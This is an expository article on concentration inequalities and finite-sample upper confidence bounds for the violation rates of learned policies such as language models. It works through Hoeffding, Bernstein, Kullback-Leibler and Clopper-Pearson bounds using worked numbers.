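# Concentration inequalities and finite-sample safety bounds for learned policies

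## What a finite-sample safety bound claims

A concentration inequality bounds how far an average, or some other function of many independent random quantities, is likely to be from its expected value. It applies directly to safety testing because a test of a learned system measures the share of trials in which something went wrong, and the people who rely on the test care about the expected value of that share.

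Suppose a company draws 1,000 prompts at random from a large pool, collects one answer to each from a language model, and finds that 5 of the answers break its safety rules. The observed rate is 0.5%, but the rate over the whole pool may well differ, since another 1,000 prompts might have produced 2 bad answers, or 9. The company wants to publish a number that the true rate probably does not exceed. With a standard exact method and a 5% allowance for error, that number is about 1.05%.

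### The terms

A policy is a rule, usually learned, that maps what a system observes to what it does. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where the system might be a robot or a driving controller. A language model also counts as a policy, provided the tester fixes its sampler, the procedure that picks each next piece of text at random from the model's predicted probabilities. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) ran one model on one prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how readily the sampler picks unlikely continuations. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. For a safety bound, these are two policies, each with its own violation rate.

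A trial is one run of the policy, from input to scored outcome. A violation is an outcome that breaks a stated safety requirement. The loss is 1 for a violation and 0 for any other outcome. The violation rate, p, is the true probability of a violation in one trial under a stated distribution of trials. The empirical violation rate is the number of observed violations divided by the number of trials, n, which here is 5/1,000.

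The meaning of p depends on the stated distribution. Nazeri and colleagues hold the prompt fixed, so their p is the chance that this one prompt produces a harmful answer, and all the randomness comes from the sampler. The company in the example draws a new prompt each time, so its p also averages over prompts. The two values can differ greatly. If one prompt in 10,000 produces a harmful answer half the time and the rest never do, then p is 50% for that prompt and 0.005% for the pool.

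Trials are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when the tester draws each one from the same distribution and no outcome affects the chances of another. The number of violations in n trials then has the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

Two more terms complete the claim. The error probability, δ, is the largest allowed probability, over repeated tests, that the reported bound is wrong. An upper confidence bound, u, is a number computed from the test data such that

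P(u ≥ p) ≥ 1 − δ, for every possible value of p from 0 to 1.

The last clause is important because nobody knows p, so the method has to work whatever p is. Current papers word their guarantees this way. For example, *C-SafeGen* (2026), a method for adding guardrails to a language model's output, certifies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk does not exceed a computed bound.

### Two probabilities in one sentence

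"With probability at least 95%, p is at most 1.05%" contains two percentages, and they concern different things.

The 1.05% bound applies to future prompts from the same pool. If p were exactly 1.05%, a million more prompts would produce about 10,500 violations. The 95% refers to repetitions of the whole test. If 100 laboratories each drew their own 1,000 prompts from the pool and applied the same formula, p would be the same for all of them, but they would count different numbers of violations and so publish different bounds. On average, at most 5 of the 100 bounds would be below p. A company that wants δ = 1% instead of 5% must report a bound of about 1.3% for the same model and the same 5 violations.

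The second probability refers to repeated tests, but in practice nobody runs the same test 100 times. The statistician Jerzy Neyman, who set out the theory of confidence limits in 1937, pointed out that the repetitions need not concern the same problem. If a statistician works on a thousand different questions and uses a valid method at the same confidence level for each, the share of correct statements approaches that level. A testing body that bounds a different model every week at δ = 5% can therefore expect, over the years, to be wrong in at most about one report in twenty.

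### Why this is not a 95% probability that the model is safe

That misreading comes partly from the word "safe" and partly from the 95%. A policy with a 1% violation rate produces 10,000 violations in a million answers, and whether that counts as safe depends on what the violations are.

Neyman considered a case in which the sample has already been drawn and the computed limits are 1 and 2. He asked whether the probability that the true value lies between 1 and 2 equals the chosen level, and answered "obviously in the negative". Only the drawing of the sample was random. Once the sample is drawn, the limits are fixed, and the true value is a constant that either lies between them or does not.

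Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call the opposite belief the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy and use a deliberately silly example to show that it can go badly wrong. Their procedure takes two independent observations of a continuous quantity. If the first is larger, it reports the whole number line as the interval for the mean; otherwise it reports an empty interval. This is a valid 50% procedure, yet anyone who sees the result can tell whether it is right. Similarly, a safety rule could ignore the test data and report u = 100% with probability 0.95 and u = 0 otherwise. That rule meets the definition of an upper confidence bound at δ = 5% but is worthless. Sensible bounds are far more useful because they use the data well, but meeting the definition does not guarantee that a bound does so.

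A valid bound can still lead to mostly mistaken approvals when the base rate of safe policies is low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* describes a tea drinker who correctly guesses five times in a row whether the tea or the milk was poured first. If this talent is very rare among the people tested, luck is still the better explanation. Now suppose 1,000 policies go through the 1,000-prompt test, 990 with a true violation rate of 1.1% and 10 with a true rate of 0.1%. A regulator approves any policy whose 95% upper bound is below 1%, which requires 4 violations or fewer. About 36 of the 1,000 bounds will fall below the policy's true rate, fewer than the 50 that δ = 5% permits. But the regulator will approve about 25 policies, and about 15 of those will have a true rate above 1%.

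Trained people routinely misread these statements. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 12 studies of how more than 5,700 students, researchers and clinicians interpret confidence intervals. In the best-known study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged whether six statements about an interval were true. All six were false, but only about 2% of participants rejected them all, and experience made no meaningful difference. Some of the questionnaires are open to dispute, as Lytsy and colleagues acknowledge, but this is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. A safety report that states "95% confidence" without explaining what it means will mislead many of its readers.

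### The Bayesian statement

Most readers want to know how probable it is, given these 5 violations, that p is below 1%. Answering this requires a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of p was before the test. Bayesian statistics combines the prior with the data to get a posterior distribution, which gives the probability that p is below 1% or in any other range.

For 0/1 scores, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses a uniform prior on p between 0 and 1. After S ones in N trials, the posterior is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S). Here S = 5 and N = 1,000, so the posterior is Beta(6, 996), and 95% of its mass lies below about 1.05%.

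The distinction between the two methods matters even though they give nearly the same number here, because the Bayesian number depends on the prior. An analyst whose prior is worth about 1,000 earlier clean answers gets roughly 0.5% from the same test. The regulator above, who knows that 99% of the policies have a true rate of 1.1%, would put the chance that this policy's rate is below 1.05% at about 0.14% after seeing 5 violations in 1,000. The confidence bound is 1.05% in all these cases.

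The Bayesian statement gives a probability for the case at hand, which the confidence bound does not, but it depends on a prior, and in a safety dispute the developer and its critics often disagree about the prior. Probably the best argument for confidence bounds in this setting is that two parties who agree on how the test was run have to accept the same number, whatever they believed beforehand.

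### Finite samples and the normal approximation

The more familiar error bars on a rate rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of n i.i.d. scores becomes approximately normal as n grows. The usual one-sided 95% upper bound is the empirical rate plus 1.645 estimated standard errors. But the theorem only describes a limit, so it does not bound the approximation error at n = 1,000. A finite-sample bound has an error probability of at most δ at every n.

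The difference is largest for rare events, the usual case in safety. Bowyer and colleagues point out that when every score is the same, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. After a test with no violations, the normal method therefore gives an upper bound of zero on the violation rate. If a policy's true violation rate is 0.1%, 37% of tests with 1,000 trials will show no violations, so a bound with a nominal error probability of 5% will be wrong 37% of the time.

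Bowyer and colleagues direct their warning at tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and this one has 1,000. But their advice fits success rates spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. Near zero, the expected count of violations, np, matters most, and here it is only one. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies reinforcement learning policies from test episodes, calls normal approximations "strictly unsafe" for critical reliability guarantees and computes its bounds from the exact binomial distribution instead. Exact bounds tend to be wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer other intervals, but for a safety claim, a bound that is too high usually does less harm than one that is too low.

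### The theory behind the bounds

The standard reference for the general theory is Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2013), *Concentration inequalities: A Nonasymptotic Theory of Independence*. As the subtitle indicates, its results hold at a fixed n and rest on independence; the book leaves dependent variables to other works. It is pure mathematics, with applications from statistics to high-dimensional geometry. The results describe when a function of many independent variables stays close to its expected value. An empirical violation rate is about the simplest such function. It concentrates because no single input affects it much, since changing one score out of 1,000 moves it by at most 0.001.

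Boucheron and colleagues trace the subject from Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality, which covers sums of independent bounded variables. Colin McDiarmid's work in the late 1980s was part of a line of research that used martingales, random sequences whose expected next value equals the present one, to extend such bounds to any function that no single input can change by much. In *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces* (1994), Michel Talagrand developed inequalities to achieve what martingales seemed unable to. The proofs were so difficult that Boucheron and colleagues admit they never got beyond a line-by-line reading of one. Michel Ledoux then found a more accessible method based on entropy, which Massart (2000) used in *About the Constants in Talagrand's Concentration Inequalities for Empirical Processes* to obtain explicit constants. Anyone reporting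 a test result needs explicit constants, because an inequality with an unspecified constant doesn't give a number.

### Three questions for every bound

Neyman noted in a footnote that the guarantee of long-run accuracy holds only if the data follow the assumed probability law. Whether a safety bound meets that condition depends on the answers to three questions.

The bound assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the company's 1,000 prompts were 100 prompts, each paraphrased ten ways, and the model treated all ten versions alike. The test would then contain 100 independent trials, and a bound computed with n = 1,000 would be far too tight.

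Without a known ceiling on the loss, the observed average cannot rule out rare, very large losses. A 0/1 score always has a ceiling, but a loss in dollars may not. If one trial in 10,000 costs 10 million dollars and the rest cost nothing, the expected loss is 1,000 dollars per trial, yet a test of 1,000 trials will show zero loss about 90% of the time.

No inequality can show whether the trials represent the use that matters, because p is defined relative to the distribution that the tester sampled. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how much this can matter. In its experiments, a model answers a question only when its stated confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise defers. The researchers set thresholds for a 20% error limit on ARC, a collection of school science questions, and then applied them to TruthfulQA, whose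 questions invite popular misconceptions. Qwen2.5-14B exceeded the limit by 1.3 percentage points. Llama3.1-8B exceeded it by 29.6 points, so about half of the answers it gave were wrong.

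## Tail bounds for an average of independent, bounded losses

The company's upper bound is 1.05% because, if the true violation rate p were higher, fewer than 5% of 1,000-prompt tests would show 5 or fewer violations. Every upper bound on p needs a similar limit on the probability that the observed rate falls far below p, in the lower tail of its distribution. In the upper tail, a test shows many more violations than p would suggest, which may waste the developer's time and money but does not make an unsafe policy look safe.

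For 0/1 losses from i.i.d. trials, the number of violations follows a binomial distribution, so we can compute its probabilities exactly. If each trial has a violation probability of p = 1%, a test of 1,000 trials shows no violations with probability 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. Tail bounds are useful when the exact distribution is unknown, for example because each prompt has its own violation probability or because a grader scores harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The test with no violations at p = 1% is still a good running example because we can compare each bound with the exact probability.

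Boucheron and colleagues derive the classical tail bounds in chapter 2 of their book, and nearly all of them come from one short argument.

### From Markov's inequality to an exponential bound

Let Y be a random quantity that is never negative. Whenever Y is at least t, it adds at least t to the average, and otherwise it adds at least zero. The expected value E[Y] is therefore at least t × P(Y ≥ t), which gives Markov's inequality:

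P(Y ≥ t) ≤ E[Y]/t, for every t > 0.

By itself, this inequality is very weak. In the running example, the expected number of harmless answers is 990, so the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.99 on the chance of 1,000 harmless answers.

It becomes stronger when Y is a well-chosen function of the quantity of interest. If Y is the squared distance of a variable Z from its mean, the result is Chebyshev's inequality:

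P(|Z − E[Z]| ≥ t) ≤ Var(Z)/t².

The number of violations has variance 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9, and a clean test is 10 below the expected count, so Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance of a clean test by 0.099. This bound holds even if the losses are uncorrelated but not independent, because their variances still add. But for a fixed gap between the observed and the true rate, the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. With 10,000 trials it is 0.0099, while the true chance of a clean test is about 2 × 10^−44.

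The exponential function does much better. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the losses, let μ₁, …, μₙ be their expected values, and let S be the sum of the losses minus its expected value. A test that looks too good has S ≤ −t for some large t. For any λ > 0, this happens exactly when exp(−λS) ≥ exp(λt), so Markov's inequality gives

P(S ≤ −t) ≤ exp(−λt) × E[exp(−λS)].

The expectation on the right is the moment generating function of S at −λ. Applying the same step to −S bounds the upper tail.

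### The product rule and the best λ

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the expected value of a product of independent variables is the product of their expected values:

E[exp(−λS)] = E[exp(−λ(X₁ − μ₁))] × … × E[exp(−λ(Xₙ − μₙ))].  **(independence)**

This is the only step of the derivation that uses independence, and it fails for the company whose 1,000 prompts are really 100 prompts, each paraphrased ten ways. If all ten paraphrases of a prompt have the same loss, they contribute the expected value of a tenth power, which is larger than the tenth power of the expected value. The true tail is therefore heavier than the one calculated from the product.

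Let ψ(λ) be the logarithm of the moment generating function of one centred loss, X − μ. For i.i.d. trials, the bound becomes

P(S ≤ −t) ≤ exp(−(λt − nψ(−λ))).

The bound holds for every λ > 0, so the tester can choose the λ that makes the exponent largest. This is the Cramér-Chernoff method, and the largest exponent is called the Cramér transform. If the average loss falls short of its expected value by ε, then t = nε. Both terms of the exponent are then proportional to n, so doubling the number of trials squares the bound.

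The method's bound is not tight for a normal variable. If the variable is centred with variance σ², then ψ(λ) = λ²σ²/2, the best λ is t/σ², and the bound is exp(−t²/(2σ²)). An exercise in the book shows that the bound still holds for every t > 0 when multiplied by 1/2, but not when multiplied by any smaller constant.

Another exercise shows that, for a non-negative variable Y, the best bound from ordinary moments, E[Y^q]/t^q minimized over whole numbers q, is never looser than the best exponential bound and can be tighter. But the moments of a sum have no product rule, so they are much harder to calculate.

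These bounds are not reliably named after the people who first proved them. Herman Chernoff published his version for i.i.d. losses in 1952 but credited it to Herman Rubin, and Harald Cramér had published a nearly identical idea in 1938. According to lecture notes from NYU, Sergei Bernstein had found a bound at least as strong many years earlier.

### Hoeffding's lemma and inequality

To get a number, the tester needs a ceiling on ψ that does not depend on unknown details of the loss. Hoeffding's lemma (Lemma 2.2 in the book) supplies one. If Y has mean zero and always lies between a and b, then

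ψ(λ) ≤ λ²(b − a)²/8, for every λ.

The proof starts by bounding the variance of a variable that lies between a and b. The variable is never farther than (b − a)/2 from the midpoint, so its mean squared distance from the midpoint is at most (b − a)²/4. The variance is also at most (b − a)²/4, because the mean squared distance from a point is smallest when that point is the mean.

Now reweight the distribution of Y by multiplying the probability of each value y by exp(λy) and then dividing by E[exp(λY)], so that the total is 1 again. This is exponential tilting. A positive λ moves weight toward large values and a negative λ toward small ones. Differentiating ψ twice gives

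ψ″(λ) = E[Y² exp(λY)]/E[exp(λY)] − (E[Y exp(λY)]/E[exp(λY)])²,

which is the variance of the tilted distribution. Tilting changes the weights but adds no new values, so the tilted variable also lies between a and b, and

ψ″(λ) ≤ (b − a)²/4.  **(boundedness)**

Finally, ψ(0) = 0 and ψ′(0) = E[Y] = 0. Since ψ″(λ) ≤ (b − a)²/4 for every λ, Taylor's theorem gives ψ(λ) ≤ (b − a)²λ²/8, which proves the lemma.

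For a normal variable with variance v, ψ(λ) is λ²v/2. Boucheron and colleagues therefore call a centred variable sub-Gaussian with variance factor v if ψ(λ) ≤ λ²v/2 for every λ. The variance of such a variable is at most v. Adding independent sub-Gaussian variables adds their variance factors. The lemma shows that every bounded variable is sub-Gaussian with variance factor (b − a)²/4.

Some authors define sub-Gaussian variables by their tails instead of their moment generating functions. The two definitions agree up to constants, but the constants matter for a safety bound. If a variable's tails satisfy the sub-Gaussian bound with factor v, Theorem 2.1 in the book guarantees the moment generating function condition only with factor 16v.

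Suppose that the i-th loss lies between aᵢ and bᵢ. The lemma bounds each factor in the product rule, and the total exponent is −λt + λ²Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²/8. It is smallest at λ = 4t/Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)². The result is Hoeffding's inequality (Theorem 2.8):

P(S ≤ −t) ≤ exp(−2t²/Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²),

with the same bound for P(S ≥ t). For losses between 0 and 1, and with p̂ for the observed average and p for its expected value, it takes the familiar form

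P(p̂ ≤ p − ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Hoeffding's inequality is appealing because it assumes little about the losses. They must be independent and have a known range, but they can have different distributions. Hoeffding's 1963 paper also covers sampling without replacement, so a company that draws 1,000 distinct prompts from a finite pool can use the same bound. The inequality also extends to martingales with bounded steps (the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality) and to functions other than sums (McDiarmid's inequality).

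Computers have checked these proofs in full detail. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) describes the definition of sub-Gaussian variables that Degenne contributed to the mathematical library of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can verify. The library also contains Hoeffding's inequality for sums of independent sub-Gaussian variables. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) adds a verified proof of McDiarmid's inequality. An error in a published safety bound is therefore much more likely to come from its assumptions than from the theorem.

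### What Hoeffding's inequality leaves out

The lemma gives the same bound wherever the mean lies within the interval, as *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) points out. This makes the bound loose when violations are rare, which can be explained by tilting the distribution.

Tilting a 0/1 loss with violation rate p produces another 0/1 loss, with rate

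q = p exp(λ)/(1 − p + p exp(λ))

and variance q(1 − q). If p = 1%, a positive λ raises q, and at λ ≈ 4.6 it reaches one half, where the variance equals the worst case of 1/4. But the lower tail uses negative λ. That moves q from 1% toward zero, so the variance never rises above its starting value of 0.0099. With p(1 − p) in place of 1/4, the rest of the proof goes through unchanged for the lower tail when p ≤ 1/2:

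P(p̂ ≤ p − ε) ≤ exp(−nε²/(2p(1 − p))).

Boucheron and colleagues credit this bound to a 1958 paper by Okamoto. According to *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (Gerbessiotis, 2025), Hoeffding's 1963 paper includes a version whose exponent depends on the mean, and applying that version to the harmless answers gives the same formula. Most users quote only the simpler exp(−2nε²), whose exponent is about 25 times smaller at p = 1%.

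### Bennett's and Bernstein's inequalities

Bennett's inequality uses variance information for losses of any kind. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent variables, none of which can exceed b, let v be the sum of their expected squares E[Xᵢ²], and let S again be their sum minus its expected value. Then (Theorem 2.9)

P(S ≥ t) ≤ exp(−(v/b²) × h(bt/v)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u.

The proof rests on the fact that (exp(u) − u − 1)/u² increases with u. Its value at λX is therefore at most its value at λb, and so

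E[exp(λX)] − λE[X] − 1 ≤ E[X²] × (exp(λb) − λb − 1)/b².

The right-hand side depends only on the ceiling b and the expected square of X. Summing over the trials gives the log moment generating function of a centred Poisson variable scaled by b. This is a natural comparison for violations because the Poisson distribution is the standard model for counts of rare events.

Since h(u) ≥ u²/(2(1 + u/3)), Bennett's inequality implies the simpler one that carries Bernstein's name:

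P(S ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2(v + bt/3))).

When bt/3 is small compared with v, this is nearly the bound for a normal variable with variance v. For much larger t, the exponent grows only linearly in t, and Bennett's version improves the exponent by a logarithmic factor.

To use either inequality for the lower tail, the tester applies it to p − Xᵢ, which is positive when a trial goes better than average. The expected squares of these variables are their variances, so v = np(1 − p) for 0/1 losses. The ceiling b drops from 1 to p, because a single harmless answer can pull the count below its expected value by only p.

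The general form of Bernstein's inequality (Theorem 2.10) replaces the ceiling with a condition on moments. It assumes that the expected squares sum to at most v and that, for every whole number q ≥ 3, the expected q-th powers of the positive parts sum to at most (q!/2) × v × c^(q−2). Then, for every s > 0,

P(S ≥ √(2vs) + cs) ≤ exp(−s).

A variable with ceiling b meets the condition with c = b/3. In the running example, v = 9.9 and c = 0.0033. Setting s = ln 20, so that the right-hand side is 5%, gives a shortfall of about 7.7 violations. The expected count is 10, so a policy with p = 1% will show at least 3 violations in 1,000 trials with probability at least 95%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a shortfall of 38.7, which makes the lower bound on the count negative and therefore uninformative.

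### Sub-gamma variables and the two tails

Behind Theorem 2.10 is a wider class of variables. A centred variable is sub-gamma on the right tail, with variance factor v and scale parameter c, if

ψ(λ) ≤ λ²v/(2(1 − cλ)), for 0 < λ < 1/c.

With c = 0 this is the sub-Gaussian condition for positive λ. A positive c allows an upper tail that eventually falls off like exp(−t/c), much more slowly than a normal tail. The name comes from the gamma distribution, which has such an upper tail but a sub-Gaussian lower tail.

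Violation counts are lopsided in the same way. They can run far above their expected value, but they cannot fall below zero. This helps safety testing, because the lower tail, the one that matters, is the thinner of the two. In fact, the lower tail does not require a ceiling on the loss at all. Another exercise in the book shows that for any independent, non-negative losses with finite expected squares,

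P(S ≤ −t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2v)), where v = ΣE[Xᵢ²].

The proof takes one line: exp(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u²/2 for every u ≥ 0, so E[exp(−λX)] ≤ exp(−λE[X] + λ²E[X²]/2).

This does not solve the problem of rare, enormous losses. For the policy that loses 10 million dollars in one trial out of 10,000, the expected squared loss is 10^10, and the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.95 on the chance of a loss-free test, close to the true 0.90. But the tester cannot learn the expected squared loss from a loss-free test. A known maximum loss limits the expected squared loss before testing begins.

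### The Kullback-Leibler form

For 0/1 losses there is no need to bound ψ, because the tester can write it down exactly for any assumed p. Carrying out the Cramér-Chernoff method with the exact function gives, for any a below p,

P(p̂ ≤ a) ≤ exp(−n × D(a‖p)), where D(a‖p) = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

D(a‖p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a 0/1 variable with rate a and one with rate p. It is zero when a = p and grows as a and p move apart. *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* (2018) explains it as the efficiency lost by compressing data from one distribution with a code designed for another.

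The best λ tilts the loss distribution so that its violation rate moves from p to exactly a. For example, if a policy with p = 1% has a violation rate of 0.5% in a test, the tilted distribution is that of an imaginary policy whose rate is 0.5%. D measures how poorly the real policy's distribution fits the data that the imaginary policy would typically produce.

Many textbooks state the bound for the upper tail only. Gerbessiotis shows that the lower tail follows by counting harmless answers instead of violations. Too few violations means too many harmless answers, and the exponent stays the same because D(1 − a‖1 − p) = D(a‖p).

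The same bound holds for any independent losses between 0 and 1, as a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare states. On that interval the curve exp(λx) lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, so

E[exp(λX)] ≤ 1 − E[X] + E[X] exp(λ).

The right-hand side is the moment generating function of a 0/1 loss with the same mean, so the 0/1 loss is the worst case for this method among all losses between 0 and 1 with that mean. Gerbessiotis also gives Hoeffding's extension to trials with different expected losses, where p is their average. The bound therefore also holds for a fixed test set in which some prompts are far more dangerous than others, provided the outcomes are independent and the claim is about the average over that set.

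Applying Pinsker's inequality, D(a‖p) ≥ 2(a − p)², to the Kullback-Leibler form gives Hoeffding's inequality, so the Kullback-Leibler form is always at least as tight, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out. It is much tighter when the observed rate is near zero, because the gap it allows between the observed and true rates then shrinks like 1/n, compared with 1/√n for Hoeffding's inequality. After a test with no failures, ten times as many trials reduce the gap by a factor of 10 instead of about 3.

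*Tighter Confidence Intervals for Rating Systems* (2019) attributes the differences among the three bounds to the variance each one uses. A loss between 0 and 1 with mean μ has variance at most μ(1 − μ). The Kullback-Leibler form in effect uses this maximum, Hoeffding's inequality uses 1/4, and Bernstein's uses the actual variance. For 0/1 losses the actual variance equals μ(1 − μ), so Bernstein's inequality has no advantage over the Kullback-Leibler form.

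For graded losses, Bernstein's inequality can give a much tighter bound than the Kullback-Leibler form. Suppose a grader gives half of all answers a harm score of 0.02 and the rest a score of 0, so that the mean is 1% and the variance is 0.0001. The Kullback-Leibler form bounds the chance that the average of 1,000 scores falls to 0.5% or less by 0.21. Bernstein's inequality gives a bound below 10^−46 if the tester knows the variance. In practice the tester has to estimate the variance from the same data, which loses some of this advantage. *Tighter Confidence Intervals for Rating Systems* warns that the usual inequality for an estimated variance performs poorly in small samples, where it often gives a bound above 1.

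### The clean test, bound by bound

For a policy with p = 1% and a test of 1,000 trials, the bounds compare as follows.

| Method | No violations | 5 or fewer violations |
|---|---|---|
| Markov, applied to harmless answers | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Hoeffding | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Chebyshev | 0.099 | 0.40 |
| Bernstein | 0.0065 | 0.28 |
| Kullback-Leibler form | 0.00004 | 0.21 |
| Exact probability | 0.00004 | 0.066 |

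A test with no violations falls 10 below the expected count. The variance of the count is 9.9, but Hoeffding's inequality uses the largest variance possible for 1,000 losses between 0 and 1, which is 250. Its exponent is therefore 100/(2 × 250) = 0.2, compared with about 5 for Bernstein's. Chebyshev's inequality also gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's here, despite its slow decline with n, because it uses the true variance.

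The Bernstein bound depends on the choice of b. A tester who sets b = 1 because the losses lie between 0 and 1 gets a valid bound of 0.023, but this is more than three times the 0.0065 given by the right choice of b.

The remaining gap, from 0.0065 down to 0.00004, is due to the shape of the distribution. Bernstein's inequality treats the lower tail as roughly normal. But a normal variable with mean 10 and variance 9.9 falls to zero or below with probability 0.0007, because it can take negative values, which a count cannot. The variance of the tilted loss shrinks toward zero as λ becomes more negative, while Bernstein's inequality in effect treats it as staying near p(1 − p). Accounting for this shrinkage doubles the exponent from about 5 to about 10.

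The Kullback-Leibler form is exact for a test with no violations because D(0‖p) = −ln(1 − p), so the bound equals (1 − p)^n, the probability of that result. Markov's inequality adds no error in this case. As λ grows, exp(−λ × count) approaches 1 for a count of zero and 0 for every other count, so its expected value approaches the probability of a zero count. For 5 or fewer violations, the best λ is finite. Counts above 5 then add to the expected value when they should add nothing, and counts below 5 add more than their probability, so the bound is about three times the true probability.

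A tester who relied on Hoeffding's inequality alone could not rule out a failure rate of p = 1% after 1,000 trials without a failure, even though only about 1 in 23,000 such tests of a policy with that rate would produce no failures. The inequality is much tighter when p is near one half, as with a jailbreak that works about half the time. If p = 50%, the chance of 450 or fewer successes in 1,000 attempts is about 0.0009, and Hoeffding's inequality and the Kullback-Leibler form both give an upper bound of 0.0067.

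## From an observed violation rate to an upper bound

A tail bound starts from a known violation rate p, but the company knows only that it observed 5 violations in 1,000 trials. To bound p from above, it can rule out every value at which fewer than 5% of such tests would show 5 or fewer violations. About 19% of tests would show that few at p = 0.8%, 6.6% at 1%, and 2% at 1.2%. The company's bound of 1.05% is the largest value it can't rule out.

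### Inverting a tail bound

Let G(k; p) be the probability of k or fewer violations in n trials when the true rate is p. For a fixed k, G falls as p rises. After counting k violations, the tester reports

u(k) = the largest p for which G(k; p) ≥ δ.

To see why this works, suppose the reported bound is too low, so that u(k) < p for the true p. Then G(k; p) < δ by the definition of u. Only counts up to some number m satisfy this, and the chance of a count that low is G(m; p), which is also below δ. At p = 1%, for example, G(4; p) is 2.9% and G(5; p) is 6.6%, so the bound is too low only after 4 or fewer violations, which happens in 2.9% of tests.

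Often the tester does not know G but has a tail inequality that puts a ceiling on it. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* that inverting the ceiling also gives a valid upper bound on the violation rate. Because the ceiling is higher than G, it falls below δ at fewer rates, so the reported bound is higher than G would give, especially when the inequality is loose.

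Inverting the tail bound is equivalent to a hypothesis test. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) starts from a limit on the risk and uses the tail bound at that limit as a p-value. For a limit of 1%, the company's p-value is 0.066, so it cannot certify the policy at δ = 5%. With 4 violations, the p-value would be 0.029 and the company could certify the policy.

### The exact binomial bound

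When losses are 0 or 1 and trials are i.i.d., no inequality is necessary, because p determines the whole distribution of the count. The tester solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, with i running from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934. If every trial is a violation, the bound is 1.

The solution is also the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, which a spreadsheet can compute. For the company, this is the 95% quantile of Beta(6, 995), which is 0.0105. The Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior used Beta(6, 996), which is why the two answers were close.

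"Exact" means only that the guarantee holds at every sample size, as *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) explains. The actual error probability can still be well below δ, as with the 2.9% above.

A sensible rule never reports a lower bound after more violations, and no such rule can report a lower bound than this one while keeping its error rate at or below 5%. For example, suppose a rule reports 1% instead of 1.05% after 5 violations. If a policy's true violation rate is 1.02%, the reported bound is too low in every test with 5 or fewer violations. About 5.9% of tests have that few, which is more than the 5% allowed.

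The other bounds are still needed for graded losses, because p does not determine their distribution. Explicit formulas are also easier to use in proofs, since they show how the bound depends on n and δ.

Both reasons apply in *SNPL*, where Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) want simultaneous guarantees for several policies on several outcomes, using data from an earlier experiment. They have to reweight the data, which makes the outcomes graded, so they combine an empirical Bernstein bound with a union bound, which divides δ among all the claims. For 100 policies and 5 outcomes, which make 500 claims, the logarithm in their formula is 9.6 at an error probability of 5%, less than three times its value of 3.4 for a single claim.

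### Hoeffding and the Kullback-Leibler form

Hoeffding's inequality is the easiest to invert. Setting exp(−2n(p − p̂)²) equal to δ and solving for p gives

u = p̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For the company, ln 20 ≈ 3.00, so the margin is 0.0387 and the bound is 0.0437. The margin does not depend on the number of violations, so this method cannot certify a rate below 3.87% from 1,000 trials.

For the Kullback-Leibler form, the tester solves

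n × D(p̂‖p) = ln(1/δ)

for the p above p̂. There is no simple formula for the solution, but D rises steadily as p moves up from p̂, so a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval. The answer here is 0.0126.

A slightly weaker bound does have a formula. The lower-tail inequality for non-negative losses, exp(−t²/(2v)), needs only the sum of the expected squares. For losses between 0 and 1, the square is never larger than the loss itself, so v is at most np. Writing L for ln(1/δ) and solving for p gives

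u = p̂ + L/n + √(2p̂L/n + L²/n²).

For 5 violations in 1,000, the upper bound is 0.0142. When p̂ is much larger than L/n, the margin above p̂ is close to √(2p̂L/n) and shrinks like 1/√n. When p̂ is zero, the margin is 2L/n.

For 0/1 losses, these bounds are never tighter than the exact Clopper-Pearson bound, because they invert an upper bound on the binomial tail, while Clopper-Pearson inverts the tail itself. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval.

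### The empirical Bernstein bound

If the tester knew the variance σ² of a single loss, Bennett's inequality would give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≤ p̂ + √(2σ² ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace σ² with the sample variance V, which the tester can compute. They first show that V is itself a concentrated quantity, since changing one loss changes nV by at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

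σ ≤ √V + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)).

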